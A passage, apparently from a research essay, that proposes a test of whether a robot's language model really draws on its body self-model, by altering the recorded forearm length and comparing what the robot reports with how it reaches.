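A language model might report that something is wrong merely because the arm has resumed motor babbling, the random movements used to learn a self-model. The engineer should therefore sometimes take the arm apart and reassemble it unchanged, and sometimes fit a longer forearm. Only a robot that uses its self-model should describe all three cases correctly.

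The robot's correct answers might come from a second record of the arm's length that plays no part in movement. To check, the engineer can change the forearm's length in the self-model from 20 cm to 12 cm while leaving the arm itself intact. If both the controller and the language model rely on that figure, the robot should say that its forearm is 12 cm long and reach 8 cm too far when it tries to touch a point at (0.30, 0.12) m. If it reaches too far but still says 20 cm, its answer comes from a source other than the self-model.

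The Gemini robot would probably fail the test, since it had no body model and its size estimates were wrong by 41 to 56 percent. The L1 robot's gripper geometry was fixed in advance, so its collision estimates would not change if the gripper did. The arm that Lou and colleagues used has a better chance of passing if the fingertip changes than if a link is shortened, because their system can remeasure the fingertip but takes the link lengths from the manufacturer's description.

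A robot might also pass only part of the test. If its plans changed but its reports did not, it would resemble JA, who could point to his arm but could not say where it was. If its reports changed but its comparisons did not, the language model would be repeating the new length without using it to reason.
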